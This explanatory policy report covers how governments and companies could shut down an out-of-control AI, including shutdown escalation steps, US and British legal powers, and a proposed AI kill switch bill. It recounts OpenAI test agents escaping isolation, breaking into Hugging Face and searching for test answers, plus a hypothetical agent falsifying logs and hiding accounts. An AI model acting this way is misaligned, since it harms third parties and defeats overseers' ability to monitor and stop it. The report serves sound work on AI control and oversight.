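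For a hostile AI, officials would move up the classes in stages, with approval from higher authorities at each one. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. For accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic "circuit breakers" that would separate the systems, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. These breakers could act much sooner than a committee, but Gruetzemacher considers them generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive.

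Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures when the AI's damage roughly equals the damage the measures themselves would do. This threshold does not account for the chance that the alarm is false or that a shutdown fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous AI is spreading, and a shutdown would prevent half of the damage it would do. The shutdown then prevents 5% of that damage on average, so it is justified only if the AI would otherwise do at least 20 times as much damage as the shutdown.

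Containment is also only the first step. If officials restored the network before neutralising the AI, inactive copies left on ordinary devices might restart, and the threat could return at almost its original size. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back first in a restricted "safe mode" while specialists check them, similar to the staged reconnection of Irish hospitals. Leaving the affected networks off for good and replacing the equipment would be the surest method, but Gruetzemacher doubts that a government would do this unless the damage already threatened humanity's survival.

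Preparation could make a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher recommends planning for interruptions to food, medicine and electricity, partly because officials who expect the harm to be manageable may be more willing to act in time. That seems plausible, and the same plans would help after a major cyberattack. Gruetzemacher also argues that good preparation could deter a hostile AI by making a takeover less likely to succeed. This argument is more speculative because it assumes that the AI would weigh its chances much as a hostile government would, and that it would believe officials were willing to order the shutdown.

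### What participants chose in RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with different groups, to test how officials and experts might approach such a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. They played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

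Each session began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to deter further aggression, including against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, so wrongly blaming China could antagonize a country whose help they needed.

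Participants in all four groups doubted that the United States could shut down the affected machines on a wide scale, and asked how to shut down only the most dangerous ones. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug before the AI reached it. They thought some measures were sensible whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

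Smith and colleagues also list capabilities that participants wanted to have before a crisis:

- a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems;
- means of communication that a rogue AI could not compromise;
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and healthcare;
- a private channel to the Chinese government for discussing a rogue AI.

The exercise shows what participants asked for, not whether those measures would work. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario. Their preferences are not fully independent of Vermeer's analysis, since Vermeer helped write the exercise report. But some participants had held senior government posts, and their doubts about a broad shutdown suggest that real officials might hesitate to order one.

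Targeted measures would do less harm to everyone else than a global internet shutdown, but officials would need to know where the AI was running and have the power to act quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that locating the AI could be difficult and that US authorities could not lawfully cut off its electricity fast enough.

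## Who could order a shutdown against an AI system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The two companies stopped the agents themselves, so no official had to decide whether to cut a network. If the companies had failed or refused, US authorities would have had no quick and clearly lawful way to disconnect the agents or cut off their electricity. A bill before Congress would let the government order AI companies to shut down their systems, but it probably would not apply to a case like this one.

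### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking a test of their ability to attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant to isolate the test from the internet, but according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls, shared their discoveries with each other and searched other companies' systems for test answers.

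Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it on its own systems, partly with AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
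| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, blocks the test and cuts outgoing connections from that research environment |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the family of models mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from that family still running and shuts it down |

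The agents depended on models running on OpenAI's own computers, so nobody had to cut off a wider network. The agents had used accounts on other services to store data and relay traffic, but those accounts could not keep them running once OpenAI stopped the models. OpenAI took six days to find the last version, although it controlled the hardware and knew what it was looking for.

OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. The alert that led to the shutdown came 11 days after the agents reached the internet on 8 July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

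### Had the agents "gone rogue"?

Some researchers object to calling the agents rogue. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around the test was extremely lax. OpenAI accepts that its safeguards fell short but describes the agents' conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

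The two descriptions are partly compatible. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software inside the test, not to break into another company. But it found in its investigation that some earlier training had rewarded cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat again. Misra's remark fits their training better than their instructions. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and carried on anyway, while others refused to take part.

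There is little sign that the agents wanted to escape human control for its own sake. OpenAI (2026) concluded from its first investigation that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Their methods were also fairly ordinary. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but familiar precautions such as isolating untrusted code and protecting credentials still applied.

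An official deciding whether to intervene would care more about whether anyone could stop the agents than about the agents' aims. RAND defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight, which can occur even when an AI pursues a goal people gave it. By that standard, the incident was arguably a limited loss of control, because the agents acted for days without OpenAI's knowledge but OpenAI could still switch them off.

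### Six steps, from monitoring to cutting the power

In their October 2026 paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI as a series of escalating steps. Cutting grid power is the last step because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who would act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer and the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
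| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer and the cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has been compromised |
| 5. Compel others to disconnect its network | Carriers, internet exchange points and the owner of a shared data centre | An order misses a connection, or rests on doubtful legal authority |
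| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In July the first three steps were enough, although the first worked late, but they may not always be enough. Anthropic, another leading AI developer, tested AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks designed to evade them. Scribner reports that the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and reliably caught only eight.

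Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which the early steps fail. A mid-sized company licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The agent gives the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It also creates accounts that nobody has listed, which defeats the second step. The original developer controls neither the adapted model nor the hardware, so it can't shut the agent down.

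Colgan and colleagues consider an AI much less dangerous than the one in Vermeer's analysis for RAND. They chose a moderate threat because officials facing a threat to civilisation might disregard legal obstacles. In a less extreme case, companies would ask for a lawful order before disconnecting a paying customer.

The responses can also fail for the same reason. An AI that deceives its operators can hide its activity, make its developer doubt that anything is wrong, and delay agreement that there is an emergency. Having six possible responses is therefore less reassuring than if each were likely to fail for a different reason.

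### Why the last two steps are weak

To disconnect a data centre against its operator's wishes, officials would have to reach every company that connects it, which may include several carriers, an internet exchange point and the building's owner. If they missed one, the AI could keep sending messages or looking for another place to run. Colgan and colleagues consider the available legal powers ill-suited to this, untested or both.

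Officials would first have to find the site hosting the AI. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where companies train models. Shutting down the right site could also cut off service to its other customers.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site when software running there is harming people thousands of miles away. Congress wrote the main federal emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for shortages, and it lets the energy secretary order generation and connections that keep electricity flowing. A newer power covers attacks on the grid itself, so it might apply to an AI that was attacking power stations, but it fits less well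 if the AI is attacking hospitals or stealing money.

A power cut might not stop the AI, because data centres have backup generators and batteries. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. An official would then need someone to enter the site and turn off the generators, or would have to stop fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out.

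In their view, the realistic way to overrule an unwilling company is through the courts. A federal judge can quickly issue a temporary restraining order, without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. In one precedent, from April 2011, a judge allowed the US government to take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details, and to send infected American computers a command to stop running it. The government had sued 13 unnamed people, so it did not have to identify the criminals first.

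Coreflood was an easier target than a rogue AI would be, because it took commands from particular servers and investigators had time to study it before they went to court. A rogue AI might copy itself within hours, so even an order obtained in a day could come too late. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

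### Existing US powers over networks

The broadest US power over networks is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It treats radio and wires differently:

- The president may close radio stations and certain other transmitters after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency.
- The president may close facilities for wire communication only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added this power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

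An AI attacking hospitals could plausibly count as a national emergency, but it would be much harder to call it a war. The president would therefore have a stronger legal basis for closing mobile masts than for closing the fibre-optic lines that carry most data-centre traffic, even though closing those lines would do more to stop an AI in a data centre.

The power over wire communications depends on a threat of war, so it would be easier to use if officials blamed a foreign government. If they did not yet know who was responsible, as in RAND's exercise, this condition could lead them to blame another country without good evidence.

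It is also uncertain how far a wartime law about wire facilities extends to routers, cloud services and data centres. No president has used it to shut down the internet, so courts have not settled the question. A president could act first and defend the order later, but companies might hesitate to comply if a judge could soon overturn it.

The government has a more specific procedure for mobile networks. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities in New York cut mobile service in road tunnels in case someone tried to detonate a bomb by phone. Officials and phone companies then drew up Standard Operating Procedure 303, which they adopted in 2006:

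1. A state's homeland security adviser, or an official of the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS), requests a shutdown.
2. A federal coordinating centre asks a series of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary.
3. The centre tells the phone companies in the area to cut service.
4. The same officials decide when service should return, and the centre passes that on.

The procedure can cover a tunnel, a bridge or a whole metropolitan area. Under it, carriers know whose shutdown request to trust, which could save time in an emergency. But it was designed for bomb threats, and cutting off nearby phones would have little effect on an AI in a data centre. Most of the procedure's text is also secret. A privacy group sued the department for it, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled largely in the department's favour.

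Local bodies can act outside the procedure. In August 2011 the operator of San Francisco's underground trains switched off mobile service in several stations for about three hours to disrupt a planned protest. It could do this because it controlled the equipment in the tunnels. California later passed a law that generally requires a court order for such cuts, except in extreme emergencies.

The government's existing power to control exports has already led one company to take AI models offline. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls barred only foreign nationals. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended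 both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

The episode shows how quickly a cooperative company can withdraw a service, and how far an order can reach beyond its stated target. It is weaker evidence about stopping a rogue AI, because Anthropic controlled the models and was willing to comply, and cutting off customers does not stop a model already running somewhere else.

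### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Congress has debated a broader shutdown power before. In June 2010 senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and require the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecoms networks, to take emergency measures. The measures would have had to be the least disruptive feasible, and would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president extended them.

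Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch". Lieberman made the label harder to reject when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability. The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president wider and less precise powers, which their bill would narrow. Their claim about the existing law had some merit, because section 706 sets no 30-day limit and does not require the least disruptive measure.

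A Senate committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. Egypt's government then cut off the country's internet in January 2011, which made any similar American power much harder to defend. When the senators introduced a new version the next month, they added a clause that denied the president any authority to shut down the internet. That bill failed too, which left the older and vaguer power in section 706 unchanged.

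### The AI Kill Switch Act

The narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give the U.S. government power over AI companies, but not over internet carriers or electricity suppliers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The bill has two tests for coverage:

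- The AI system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices.
- The company must offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Companies that pass both tests would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. DHS could change the definitions each year, so the thresholds might not last.

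DHS could issue a shutdown order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
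- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes the shutdown power as applying to AI that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text goes further and could let officials order a shutdown before anyone had been hurt, if an AI concealed something or pursued an unintended goal. But an AI might hide only a trivial shortcut from a monitor, and the proportionality requirement would then be the main protection against an excessive order.

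A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If officials did not reply within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of receiving it.

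Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million. The $20 million fine would be almost 15 times the average daily income from the system for a company that had only just passed the revenue test, but about 15% of a day's income for one that earned $50 billion a year. The larger company might be willing to pay that for a short time. DHS could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, and the company would find it harder to treat a judge's order as a business expense.

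Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, because after that the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest leadership post on 18 November, so a new version would have an influential sponsor.

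### Why the bill would probably have missed the July incident

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began inside such a test. The bill also covers companies that offer their technology to others, whereas the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. On the most natural reading, DHS could not have ordered OpenAI to shut that model down.

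A lawyer could argue that the exemption did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. They also attacked a real company, which no longer looks like a test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have replied that the exemption still covered the whole episode. It would be better to resolve this ambiguity before an emergency than to leave it for a court to decide during one.

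Congress could fix this by ending the exemption as soon as a system gets outside its test environment. Companies could still provoke dangerous behaviour in isolation, which they need to do to find it. The bill could also cover unreleased models above the computing threshold, since developers often test their most capable systems before releasing them to customers.

The bill would not cover the adapted model that Colgan and colleagues describe either. The mid-sized company running it might earn far less than $500 million, and the large developer that licensed the original model could not switch off the adapted one. The same problem would arise with a stolen copy. The bill works best while a large company still controls the AI, which is also when that company is most likely to be able to stop it without an order.

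### Britain's refusal

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) leads with the argument that such a switch would not protect Britain from superintelligent AI created in the United States. This is a sound objection to relying on a national switch, because British ministers can't order an American company to shut down its data centre in Virginia, and an AI there could attack British hospitals over the internet.

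A British power to shut down AI systems could still be worth having even if those systems can also run abroad. It could stop copies running in Britain's own data centres or keep an AI from using them as a refuge. Countries could also agree to act on each other's shutdown requests, but such an agreement would be of little use if some of them had no domestic power to do so.

In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 lets ministers direct the telecoms regulator to have a provider's service suspended or restricted to protect public safety or national security. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week. Neither law was written for AI, but together they give ministers a clearer starting point for ordering a shutdown than section 706 gives an American president.

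### Should governments have the power in advance?

The main argument for a standing power is speed. Without one, officials would spend the first hours of an emergency looking for a legal basis, while companies asked whether they could be sued for complying. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Requiring companies to maintain and test a shutdown switch would be useful even if the government never issued an order, because the companies could use it themselves.

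Opponents worry about who would decide, which Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, points out would be the Trump administration. The objection applies to any government, since an official could threaten a company with a shutdown for political reasons and cite a minor act of concealment by its model as justification. There are some grounds for concern in other countries' records. Russia's drone defences also produced a whitelist that can restrict news, and in India, government officials make up the committees that review shutdown orders.

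A mistaken order could also do serious harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses that depend on a model would lose it without warning. If a hospital or a water company had built the model into its work, a false alarm could endanger people. The bill would require DHS to consider this risk, and suggests moving essential users to a backup or an earlier version of the model, which would help only if they had prepared for the change.

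A hacker who gained access to the shutdown switch could take down every service that relied on the model, and a hostile AI might try to disable the switch before anyone could use it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, so companies would also need a physical way to turn off the machines.

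*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. H.R. 9917 partly answers each question for large AI companies. Its most obvious omission is a time limit. An order under the 2010 bill would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed it, but a DHS order under H.R. 9917 could last until the department withdrew it or a court struck it down.

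A better arrangement would let officials order a shutdown immediately, but the order would expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. The UN human rights office asks for approval beforehand, but when there is no time for that, a quick review afterwards would at least limit how long a mistake or an abuse could last. The case for a standing power is also stronger for shutting down one company's model than for cutting off a network, because fewer people would lose a service and the order would stop the AI itself rather than its connections.

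Officials would also need people who could carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to do it. H.R. 9917 would make AI companies keep a working switch, but it would not require carriers, data-centre owners or utilities to prepare for a shutdown. If an AI got beyond its developer's control, officials would have to call on these other companies, some of which might never have practised disconnecting a customer in an emergency.
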